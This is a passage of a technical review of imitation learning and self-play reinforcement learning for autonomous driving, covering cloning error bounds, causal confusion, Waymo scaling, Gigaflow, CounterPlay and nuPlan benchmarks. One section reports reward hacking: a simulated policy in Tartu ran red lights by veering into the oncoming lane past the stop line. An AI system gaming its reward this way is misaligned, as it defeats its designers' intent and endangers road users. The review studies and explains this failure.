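The $T^2$ bound has long been a standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a common choice of penalty largely avoids it. They analysed the logarithmic loss,

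$$\sum \log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid x)}$$

which is small when the policy gives a high probability to the action $a$ that the expert took after observing $x$. With $n$ recorded drives by an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

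with probability at least $1 - \delta$. $R$ is the largest total reward a drive can earn. If the only reward is 1 for arriving safely, $R$ stays at 1 and the bound doesn't grow with the length of the drive. If every decision earns its own reward, $R$ grows with $T$, and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, not to its square.

The proof works with whole drives. The policy and the expert pass through the same states until the policy first departs from the expert, so the chance that a drive includes a departure is the same whether it is measured over the expert's drives or the policy's. The older bound is still correct for a given error rate per decision, but Foster and colleagues do not use that rate. They derive the chance of any departure from the number of recorded drives. They also prove that no method can improve on their result for every set of candidate policies, even if it consults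 the expert as DAgger does. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

Human driving fits these assumptions only loosely. The result requires policies that share parameters across time steps, as neural networks normally do, and one of the candidate policies must reproduce the expert exactly. But a human may react to a siren that a policy without a microphone cannot detect. The same person may also pass the van one day and wait the next. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert varies, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of $T$, and that consulting the expert does not remove this worst case.

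A policy that chooses between "brake" and "accelerate" can match the expert exactly, but one that sets a steering angle may output 2.01 degrees where the human steered 2.00. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such errors can grow exponentially with $T$, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. An error that grows by 5% per decision becomes about 1,500 times larger over 150 decisions, which turns 1 millimetre into 1.5 metres.

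They imagine two vehicles that respond differently to control, each with an expert who keeps it steady. The expert's way of steering one vehicle would destabilise the other, and the recordings are too few to show which vehicle the policy is driving. Not steering would keep either vehicle stable but fail to copy the expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert therefore risks making one of the vehicles unstable.

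Other kinds of policy can avoid this problem. Some commit to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies produce an action by refining random noise in steps. In simulations of a system designed to be difficult, plain cloning did badly, a diffusion policy did better, and a diffusion policy that committed to several actions did better still. Over time, though, all of them did worse than applying no control, which shows how different the system is from a car on a road. If disturbances grow by themselves, the exponential worst case applies to every method that learns only from recordings.

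Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning limits its errors when the expert's drives are sufficiently spread out and the expert's corrections keep the system stable. A driver who wanders a little and corrects may therefore provide better training data than one who holds the centre of the lane perfectly.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A policy can also fail by copying the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on this view can learn to brake when the indicator is on, which matches the recordings well. When the policy drives by itself, the indicator stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy may never start braking, even with a pedestrian ahead. A policy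 trained on the same images with the dashboard masked has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead.

If driving is recorded as ten observation-action pairs a second, three seconds of braking produces 30 pairs. In perhaps one of them, the driver has just pressed the brake and the brake indicator is still off; in the other 29 it is on. A policy that relies on the indicator gets those 29 right. Another 10,000 hours of similar driving would add more braking episodes, but the indicator would be on in roughly the same proportion of pairs, so it would remain an excellent predictor.

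De Haan and colleagues tested this on toy control problems and Atari games by adding the previous action to what the policy observed. Policies that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did see it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action matched held-out recordings better but played worse.

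The car's recent path can have the same effect as the indicator, because a driver who is braking now was probably braking a tenth of a second ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A copycat policy that has stopped behind the van would tend to stay there. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better, but it needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the policy without it, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision figures varied widely, and extra inputs can harm a policy in other ways, so these results suggest but don't prove that causal confusion made the driving worse.

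An intervention can show what causes the driver's actions when the recordings cannot. If someone switches the indicator on by hand and the human driver does not brake, the indicator does not cause the braking. De Haan and colleagues automate this idea. Each of $n$ features in the input either influences the expert or doesn't, which gives $2^n$ hypotheses, or more than a billion for the 30 features they used in Pong. They train one network with random subsets of features hidden, so that it can act under any of these hypotheses. To choose among the hypotheses, they either let the network act under different ones and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in the states where the hypotheses disagree most.

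Trying policies out closed most of the performance gap on two control tasks within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also worked on them, with far fewer questions than DAgger, but was ineffective on the Atari games. None of these trials involved driving, where a car testing the hypothesis "brake only when the indicator is on" could hit someone. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for an expert or a reward by intervening only on the state in which each run starts. The paper applies this method to two small control problems.

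Developers can avoid such trials if they already know which cue is misleading. They can mask the dashboard, and the copycat work trains from recordings alone because it assumes in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. As with written rules, somebody has to think of the problem first. If nobody has, the data must include cases in which the cue and the driver's real reason do not occur together, such as drives in a car with a broken indicator.

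### CARNOVEL: new roads and an ensemble

Filos, Tigas and colleagues introduced CARNOVEL, a test of such failures, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). They trained imitation policies in one town in the CARLA simulator and tested them on abnormal turns, hills, roundabouts and busy streets. Two earlier methods, trained in that same town, had succeeded on nearly 100% of drives in a second town. On CARNOVEL's roundabouts, they succeeded on 20% and 8%.

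Filos and colleagues' own method trains several models on the recordings. Each model scores a possible plan by how likely the expert would have been to drive it. The models tend to agree on familiar roads, where the data constrain them, and to disagree elsewhere, so the variance of their scores,

$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big]$$

serves as a warning, where $q_k$ is the $k$-th model, $y$ the plan and $x$ the observation. (This $u$ has nothing to do with the $u$ in the DAgger bound.) The planner can then choose the plan with the best average score or the plan whose worst score is highest. Suppose three models give one plan scores of −1, −9 and −8, and another −3, −3 and −4. A planner that used only the first model would pick the first plan, but both ensemble methods pick the second.

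The table gives the percentage of drives that reached their destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Test | Drives per method | Single model | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 70 | 74 | 84 | 87 |
| Hills | 40 | 70 | 98 | 88 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Busy streets | 110 | 47 | 65 | 63 |

The ensembles did better on every test, though the margins of error are large, and more than half of the roundabout drives still failed. Filos and colleagues also looked at the models' uncertainty four seconds before crashes. They found that disagreement within the ensemble, measured by variance, helped predict the crashes, while the single model's score did not. This warning can still fail if all the models learned the same misleading cue and agree on the wrong plan.

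In a version called AdaRIP, the car requested an expert's help whenever the variance passed a threshold, recorded the expert's driving and immediately updated the models. Success rates on the hardest tests rose with the number of these demonstrations. Models updated through this kind of online adaptation can lose what they learned earlier, a known problem that Filos and colleagues did not try to solve.

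The expert in these experiments was CARLA's rule-based autopilot, not a person. It made the original recordings without any noise in its steering or pedals, so the data probably contained few examples of recovering from small errors, which the theory suggests cloning needs. The autopilot also supplied the help on unfamiliar roads, so a rule-based driver could demonstrate driving on roads where policies copied from it failed. These results date from 2020 and are better evidence about the mechanism than about how well current systems drive.

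### Does scale solve the problem?

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published the largest test of how more data and computation affect imitation. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used about half a million hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at a time. The models received positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights from the previous 5 seconds, not camera images.

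Prediction error fell steadily as the computing budget grew, roughly as a power law:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on training, $b$ is negative, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computation does not lower. To make the best use of ten times the computation, Waymo would need about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many training examples.

The closed-loop tests matter more for driving. Baniodeh and colleagues gave the models a route and let them drive in simulation for 30 seconds, with a new decision every tenth of a second. Each run involved 300 decisions, twice as many as in the worked example above, and the models could see their own recent movements, the condition in which the copycat problem should appear. Larger training budgets still led to fewer failures, so neither compounding error nor causal confusion stopped scale from helping. One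 possible reason is that the models chose movements from a fixed list instead of outputting exact values, which Baniodeh and colleagues suggest may limit compounding.

However, they counted a run as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had, so total failures could fall mostly because the policy matched human speeds better. The simulated traffic combined replayed recordings with agents that imitated human drivers, so it probably contained little behaviour that the recordings lacked. Baniodeh and colleagues say that their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop failures. They also don't know whether the floor reflects the real unpredictability of traffic or the limits of their data and inputs. They note that Yao and colleagues, who used far less computation, found that their largest models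 overfitted.

A large dataset can still contain very few examples of a rare event. An event that happens once in a million miles would appear five or six times in 5.6 million miles, among 541 million overlapping training examples, many of which show driving straight. More of the same driving reduces $\epsilon$ on the states that human drivers visit often, but the policy can remain poor in other states.

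Choosing which scenarios to include may therefore help more than adding data. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a study by Zheng and colleagues that used 30,000 hours of driving in 23 kinds of scenario. Performance rose with the amount of data, and increasing the share of rare scenarios brought significant gains. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) says the study found that favouring rare scenarios worked better than random sampling. But developers can add only scenarios that someone has recorded or thought to simulate.

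Recording other people's driving is a cheaper way to add variety to the training data. Baniodeh and colleagues found that 10 miles of observing other road users were equivalent to 2 to 3 miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. Other drivers drift, brake late and squeeze through gaps that trained safety drivers would avoid, so their recordings may include some of the states that a policy's mistakes produce. However, all the observations came from Waymo's cars, and it isn't clear that the ratio would hold for footage from elsewhere.

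None of this shows whether scale helps with a kind of situation that is entirely missing from the data. To find out, Waymo could remove every roundabout from its recordings, train models of increasing size on the rest, and see whether the larger ones handle roundabouts better. Baniodeh and colleagues did not run such a test.

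## What does practice in simulation add, and what does it get wrong?

Recordings of careful drivers contain few near-crashes, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning gets into them through its own mistakes. A simulated crash uses only computing time, so developers can let the policy crash as often as it needs to in order to learn.

### One decision behind the van

The car is behind the delivery van again. An oncoming car will arrive in 6.9 seconds, and passing the van takes 7 seconds. The reward is 1 for getting past, −1 for a collision and 0 at every other moment.

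1. The policy receives the state, which includes the road layout and the position and speed of each vehicle. It gives pulling out and waiting a probability of 0.5 each, and picks one at random.
2. Suppose it picks pulling out. The simulator moves both cars forward in small steps until they collide, and the reward is −1.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward usually follows from a given state. Here it had predicted 0.2. The result was 1.2 lower, so the action has an "advantage" of −1.2.
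4. Training makes pulling out less likely in this state and in similar ones. In another trial the policy waits, passes later and earns 1. That is an advantage of 0.8, so training makes waiting more likely.
5. The updated policy drives again, and the cycle repeats.

These numbers are invented. A real policy outputs a steering angle and an acceleration about ten times a second, so pulling out takes a long series of actions, and the critic helps identify which of them made things worse. The random choice in the first step also matters, because a policy that always waited would never generate data showing that a longer gap is safe.

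Most of the driving systems below use an update method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each recorded action, PPO compares its probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the experience. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two and $A$ the advantage, training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

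where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two limits (0.8 and 1.2 are common choices). In the example, an update gains nothing by pushing the probability of pulling out below 0.4 or the probability of waiting above 0.6. The limits keep the policy from changing drastically on the evidence of a few drives.

Training also discounts later rewards, usually by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, the reward for arriving is worth only 74% as much if the car arrives three seconds later. Training therefore favors faster arrival, even without an explicit penalty for waiting.

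The same process corrects the steering drift that makes a cloned policy fail. A policy that drifts 24 cm off centre keeps driving, hits the kerb and loses reward. After many such drives, the critic assigns a low value to being off centre and heading outwards, and steering back has a positive advantage, so the policy learns to recover without demonstrations of recovery.

### Adding a reward to imitation

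Waymo researchers combined the two kinds of training in 2022. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments, and trained a policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first part is the expected reward, and the second rises as the policy gives more probability to what the human did. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

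The reward covered only collisions and leaving the road. The collision term was zero while the car stayed at least a metre from other vehicles and fell to −1 at contact. The off-road term began to fall a metre inside the edge of the road and reached −2 a metre outside it. Lu and colleagues left speed, comfort and courtesy to the imitation term, so they did not have to define good driving.

On the hardest scenarios, this policy collided or left the road over 38% less often than policies trained by imitation alone. Policies trained by reinforcement learning alone also did worse, and they swerved and accelerated abruptly. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so these tests could not show how the policy would negotiate with another driver.

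### Gigaflow

In self-play, copies of the policy also drive the other vehicles, so the traffic reacts and becomes more competent with training. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way without any recordings of human driving. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once on one computer with eight graphics processors. In each world, up to 150 road users travelled between random starting points and destinations. They drove on eight artificial road maps, which the simulator stretched, skewed and mirrored for variety.

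One network with six million parameters controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Gigaflow gave each one its own list of numbers so that they would behave differently. Some numbers described the vehicle, such as its length, width and steering response. Others set how much each part of the reward counted: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. An agent with a low weight on red lights learned to run them, and a rare few agents would drive against the traffic. Each agent received only its own numbers, so it had to cope with neighbours that might not stop. After training, developers can set the numbers to get the kind of driving they want.

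Most driving is uneventful even in such traffic, and the critic predicts it well, so the advantages are close to zero and the policy learns little from it. Gigaflow therefore discarded up to 80% of the experience and trained on the moments that turned out better or worse than the critic predicted.

The full run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days, roughly 10,000 times the distance in the San Francisco recordings that Waymo used in 2022. At less than $5 per million km, the computing cost under $8,000. Driving improved with more experience in a test where an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided one another but could not merge across several lanes, and after 100 billion they all got through. The policy also learned to pass a vehicle that had stopped unexpectedly in the road, whereas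 IDM would wait behind it indefinitely.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested this one policy, without further training, on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. It beat the previous best result on each, although the earlier systems had been trained or designed by hand for one benchmark. It scored 93 out of 100 on the test routes of the CARLA Leaderboard, where the driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for infractions.

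The team blamed most of the remaining infractions on the benchmarks. In CARLA, they attributed 33% to gridlock among the simulator's own cars, 20% to pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to anyone, and 16% to unreliable checks on stop signs and red lights. In Waymax, they judged only five of 187 collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. These are the developers' own judgements, though they published videos of the infractions. There is some reason to doubt that the benchmark is to blame for the 20%, because children do run into real roads and a careful driver slows down where a child might do so.

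In simulation, the learned policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The same network drove every simulated vehicle, with every driver set to put safety first and less random disturbance than in training. The result shows that the policy can share a road with careful copies of itself for a very long time, but it provides little evidence about how the policy would drive among people.

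### What the simulator left out

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did all of this work in simulation and largely left out perception. The policy received lists of objects, lanes and traffic lights, with some noise and some things hidden, and never had to find a pedestrian in a camera image. It still drove well on maps and object lists from nuPlan and Waymax, which were derived from real sensor data. These had flaws such as missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appeared at the last moment. This is good evidence that the policy can handle new combinations of familiar things.

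Gigaflow is much weaker evidence about new objects, because it represented every static obstacle as a vehicle that does not move. The policy's inputs would represent a sofa on the road as a parked car. They would not include a driver leaning out to wave the car past. *SHRED* (2026), a later self-play project, adds that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists moved by the same equations and chose destinations in the same way as its cars. *TerraZero* (2026) makes a similar criticism and notes that all its training maps were synthetic.

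Training with varied physics helps a policy cope with a vehicle that responds unexpectedly, but only within the range chosen for training. When researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build on Gigaflow, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers varied the strength of the steering and acceleration by up to 10% in training, without giving the policy the values. They also varied the road's friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3. Even at 0.7, a car can brake at nearly 7 metres per second squared, so a car on ice that can brake at only 1 would be far outside the training range.

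### The red lights in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies on a map with 436 km of lanes in Tartu, their own city, where they want to drive a real car. On the CARLA Leaderboard routes, the policies scored 30 and 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

Much of that gap may come from differences in training. Each policy had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. One practised for 630 simulated years and the other, which used a Transformer network, for 57, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow's. Gigaflow had also trained on variants of CARLA's maps, so the benchmark's roads were less new to it. The result shows that a smaller team cannot yet count on getting Gigaflow's results from the published description, but given these differences, it doesn't show that the method fails when someone else uses it.

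The Transformer policy's collisions with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's. It lost most of its points by leaving the route, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of its red-light violations and found that about 84% came from a difference between how training and CARLA defined a violation. In training, a car broke the rule if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line on green but has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes.

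In the other 16%, or about 18 cases, the policy ran the red light without a penalty. The simulator drew each stop line across only the lane entering the intersection, so the policy moved into the oncoming lane and drove past the end of the line.

The reward favors this detour. At the settings used for the tests, touching a red line subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching a waypoint adds 0.25. Waypoints are about five seconds apart, so waiting for ten seconds gives up roughly 0.5. A second spent facing the wrong way in the oncoming lane subtracts at most about 0.25. This rough calculation ignores discounting and the danger of meeting another car, but it ranks the detour first, waiting second and running the light last.

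Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a policy earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. It is a specification failure, because the engineers meant "do not enter the intersection on red" but wrote "do not touch this line on red". The training worked correctly on the rule as written. As with a rule-based planner, a person had to turn a traffic law into a condition that a computer could check, but here that condition is in the reward and the simulator.

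Gigaflow also needed corrections. Its first test for leaving the road checked a vehicle's centre and four corners. A car could have straddled a traffic island with all five points on the road, so the developers added a separate check for that. They also found gaps in the map, some less than a millimetre wide, that made cars count as off the road when they were on it. They trained many policies, watched their collisions and fixed the errors they found, much as the Boss team did with its replay software.

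Engineers who move the rules into the reward don't have to write a condition for every distance and speed, but a gap in the reward can be more dangerous than a gap in a planner's rules. A planner with no rule for passing stays behind the van, while reinforcement learning tries so many actions that it tends to find the unsafe ones engineers forgot to penalize.

Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through an intersection on red, which would close this loophole. They expect some other rules to be harder to write. They have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has properly given way at a stop line, and they gave the policy no reward for giving way there.

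The policy learned its own convention for who goes first. In 63 staged meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road, there were no crashes, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in one scene. At crossings where a pedestrian was already walking, the policy drove in front of the pedestrian in 15% of cases and usually passed behind. Such conventions can work among cars that all follow them, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait.

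### Thirty minutes of human driving

Many driving conventions can satisfy a reward for arriving safely, so self-play can settle on one that no human uses. *SPACeR* (2025) addressed this by rewarding the policy for staying close to a large model trained on human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how little human data would be enough in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

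They first cloned a policy from a small set of recordings and froze it. This "anchor" then took part in the self-play training of a new policy, which minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi$ the new policy and $o$ what the car observes. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the anchor gives yielding a probability of 0.9. A policy that yields with probability 0.8 has a penalty of about 0.04, and one that yields with probability 0.1 has a penalty of about 1.76. The new policy can therefore depart from human habits when the reward for doing so is large enough.

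The only rewards were 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues then placed each policy among recorded human traffic in 10,000 scenes it had not trained on.

| Human driving used for the anchor | At-fault collisions (%) | Left the road (%) | Reached the goal without either a collision or leaving the road (%) |
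|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

Thirty minutes of driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. An imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. But the share of fully successful drives hardly changed, partly because the anchored policy left the road about twice as often.

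The anchored policy's remaining collisions were also milder. Only 2% of its at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 23% for the unanchored policy. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above that threshold. The unanchored policy finished its drives in 3.8 seconds on average and the anchored one in 6.4, which fits the incentive to hurry that discounting creates. Cornelisse and colleagues also describe the anchored policy as keeping longer distances and cutting in less.

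The "thirty minutes" includes only the driving that the anchor copied, but the training scenes took their roads, starting positions and destinations from a much larger set of Waymo recordings. The recorded traffic in the tests could not react, so a policy did not benefit from signalling its intentions well and could be hit by a car that a human driver would have stopped. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

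### Rewinding a failure

Some failures persist even after long practice. A policy trained by self-play may keep waiting for a gap that never comes, much like the rule-based planner behind the van, and another billion steps of the same practice usually don't fix this. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) went back to a moment before the failure and tried again, which is possible only in a simulator.

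Their starting policy had already trained for 100 billion steps and, like Gigaflow's, could drive in several styles. After a failed drive, CounterPlay does the following:

1. It looks at the critic's estimates for up to six seconds before the failure and sets a threshold halfway between the highest of them and the estimate at the failure. If the estimate fell from 0.8 to −0.4, the threshold is 0.2. The retry starts from the last stored moment at or above it.
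2. It restores every vehicle to that moment and repeats the drive in the original style and in five others, from cautious to aggressive. The other vehicles react to what the car does.
3. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle has a collision or leaves the road when it would not have done so before, or does so earlier.
4. It runs the best retry once more with new random choices, to check that the success was not luck.
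5. It trains the policy, in its normal style, to choose the actions that worked.

About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those passed the second run. The procedure used a billion additional steps, including those in failed attempts.

Wei and colleagues tested the result on BehaviorBench, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found that more self-play alone does not prepare a policy for other kinds of traffic. On the benchmark's 1,000 most interactive tasks, each repeated in eight kinds of traffic, the starting policy ran out of time in 23% of runs. CounterPlay turned 46% of those timeouts into safe arrivals, compared with 5% for an equal amount of ordinary self-play. The average score rose from 58.5 to 66.6 with CounterPlay and to 58.7 with ordinary self-play.

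The choice of style mattered most. When retries kept the original style, the score reached only 59.8. CounterPlay may therefore have simply made the policy more aggressive, and the tests partly support that. Switching the starting policy to its aggressive style, with no new training, raised its score to 69.9. But it then caused collisions in 4.4% of runs, compared with 2.6% for CounterPlay in its normal style and 1.9% in its aggressive style. Ordinary self-play had the fewest collisions in the normal style, at 2.2%, so CounterPlay's extra arrivals may have come with a small loss of safety.

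CounterPlay can find only solutions that its five hand-picked driving styles can produce. If all five would stay behind the van, going back to try another style will not help.

### From boxes to camera images

A policy trained on lists of objects cannot drive from a camera. Practising on realistic images would be slow, because the simulator must draw every frame and a large network must process it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two policies.

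First, a small "teacher" learned from object lists through 25 billion steps of self-play, using a method adapted from Gigaflow. A larger "student" then learned from pictures in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. The student drove every car in the scene. At each state the student reached, the teacher took over in a separate copy of the simulation, and the student learned to plan the path the teacher drove. This is DAgger with a trained policy in place of the human expert. In a test with a smaller network, this method reached a given level of driving in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from the same pictures.

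Finally, Rowe and colleagues paired real camera images with box drawings of the same scenes. They froze the part of the student that plans and retrained only the part that processes images, so that each camera image produced nearly the same internal values as its drawing. Without this matching, one version scored 18.5 instead of 33.2.

Rowe and colleagues tested their students in HUGSIM, which reconstructs real streets as photorealistic scenes and lets the car's actions take effect. A student that outputs a single path scored 33.2, while the same network trained by cloning human driving scored 20.7. For a stronger design that chooses among 64 paths, the student's advantage was much smaller, at 38.5 against 35.7. On the most extreme scenes, the cloned version of that design scored higher, at 32.5 against 21.6. It often drove fast enough to escape cars that were trying to cause a collision,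 while the student gave way and got stuck. Over all the scenes, the cloned version hit things at an average of 5.3 metres per second and the student at 2.0.

One example repeats the drift problem from behaviour cloning almost exactly. The student and the cloned policy both started close to the edge of the road, where a slow, careful turn was needed. The student slowed down and steered back into the lane, but the cloned policy drifted off the road.

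These are still simulated drives, and the student learned from the real images to recognise only what the box drawings could represent. Gigapixel has no debris, odd obstacles, weather or changes in lighting, so the teacher never practised with them. The teacher also has information that a camera may miss. For example, it may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind the delivery van because the pedestrian is on its list. The student gets only a picture of the van and an instruction to brake. Depending on how often that happens in training, it may learn to slow down beside every van or not to slow down beside vans at all.

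## Which copes better with unfamiliar traffic in controlled tests?

Since 2023, several research groups have tested rule-based planners and learned policies in the same simulated scenes and scored them with the same formula. The rule-based planners won the first comparison by a wide margin, but later results are mixed. Rule-based planners beat purely learned ones in roadworks, a self-play policy did better in dense city traffic, and in September 2026 a learned policy beat the rule-based planners on the original test. How far these results apply to unfamiliar situations depends on each test's scenes and scoring.

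### Val14

The first comparison used nuPlan, the simulator that recreates 15-second scenes from recorded driving. Dauner and colleagues chose 1,118 scenes of 14 types and called the set Val14. In a closed-loop test, nuPlan computes

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j q_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The $q_j$ are marks between 0 and 1 for progress, speed, comfort and time to collision, and the $w_j$ are their weights. The multipliers $m_i$ are all 1 unless the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives against traffic or makes too little progress, each of which lowers one of them, usually to zero. nuPlan's open-loop score covers the next 8 seconds of the planned path.

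| Planner | Type | Closed loop, IDM traffic | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Recorded human drive | – | 80 | 94 | 100 |

IDM, a formula from 2000, drove better than every learned planner in the comparison. PDM-Closed, which picks the best of 15 IDM plans, did far better than IDM.

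However, this test mostly used familiar traffic. The learned planners had been trained on about 177,000 scenes from the same dataset, so they lost at the kind of driving they had been trained for. Val14 also hardly tests PDM-Closed's main weakness, its inability to change lanes. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. The simulation was at fault in 20, for example because it started the car off the road or made an object appear right in front of it. In another eight, the IDM traffic drove unsafely, for example by running a red light. Thirteen were basic mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line, and the other ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging vehicles. None of the 51 scenes required the car to negotiate a lane change.

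### Why good forecasts went with poor driving

The open-loop scores in the table rank the planners in almost the opposite order to the closed-loop scores. The clearest case is PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the car's recent motion and the next 120 metres of the lane's centreline. It had the best open-loop score because a human driver's path over the next 8 seconds usually follows the lane at a fairly predictable speed. But it receives no information about other vehicles or pedestrians, so it could still hit a stopped van.

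The two scores also depend on different parts of the plan. nuPlan's steering controller uses only the first 2 seconds of the planned path before the planner makes a new one. An error of 5 metres at the 8-second mark therefore lowers the open-loop score but doesn't affect the steering. An error of 20 cm in the first half second barely changes an average over 8 seconds, but it moves the car, so the next plan starts from the wrong place. In one scene that Dauner and colleagues illustrate, PDM-Open extrapolated its early errors until it left the road. IDM chose a different lane from the human in the same scene, so its forecast was badly wrong, but it stayed on the road.

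Dauner and colleagues also found a pattern that resembles the copycat problem. Adding two seconds of the car's own past motion to a version of PDM-Open that lacked the centreline raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score in IDM traffic from 51 to 38. Among the learned planners, PlanCNN had the worst open-loop score and the best closed-loop scores. Dauner and colleagues suggest this may be because it receives no information about its own car's motion.

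Rule-based models show the same trade-off between forecasting and driving. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² raised its forecasting score from 38 to 48 but lowered its driving score from 77 to 54. A developer who tuned the planner on forecast error would have chosen the setting that drove worse.

### interPlan and the reward for failing safely

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan because Val14 was too easy. InterPlan has 80 altered scenes. Fifty contain obstacles or pedestrians, with ten scenes for each of five kinds, and 30 involve lane changes, with ten each in light, medium and heavy traffic. The team did not train any planner on these scenes.

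PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42, still the highest among the established planners. The table separates the 30 lane-change scenes from the other 50, and its averages for the two groups come from the published scores for each kind of scene.

| Planner | Type | All 80 scenes | Lane-change scenes | Other 50 scenes | Reached the right lane (%) | Avoided collisions in lane-change scenes (%) |
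|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 62 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| IDM | Rules | 31 | 61 | 13 | 0 | 100 |
| IDM with MOBIL | Rules | 31 | 54 | 17 | 52 | 80 |
| DTPP | Learned | 25 | 37 | 18 | 33 | 93 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 25 | 28 | 23 | 40 | 43 |

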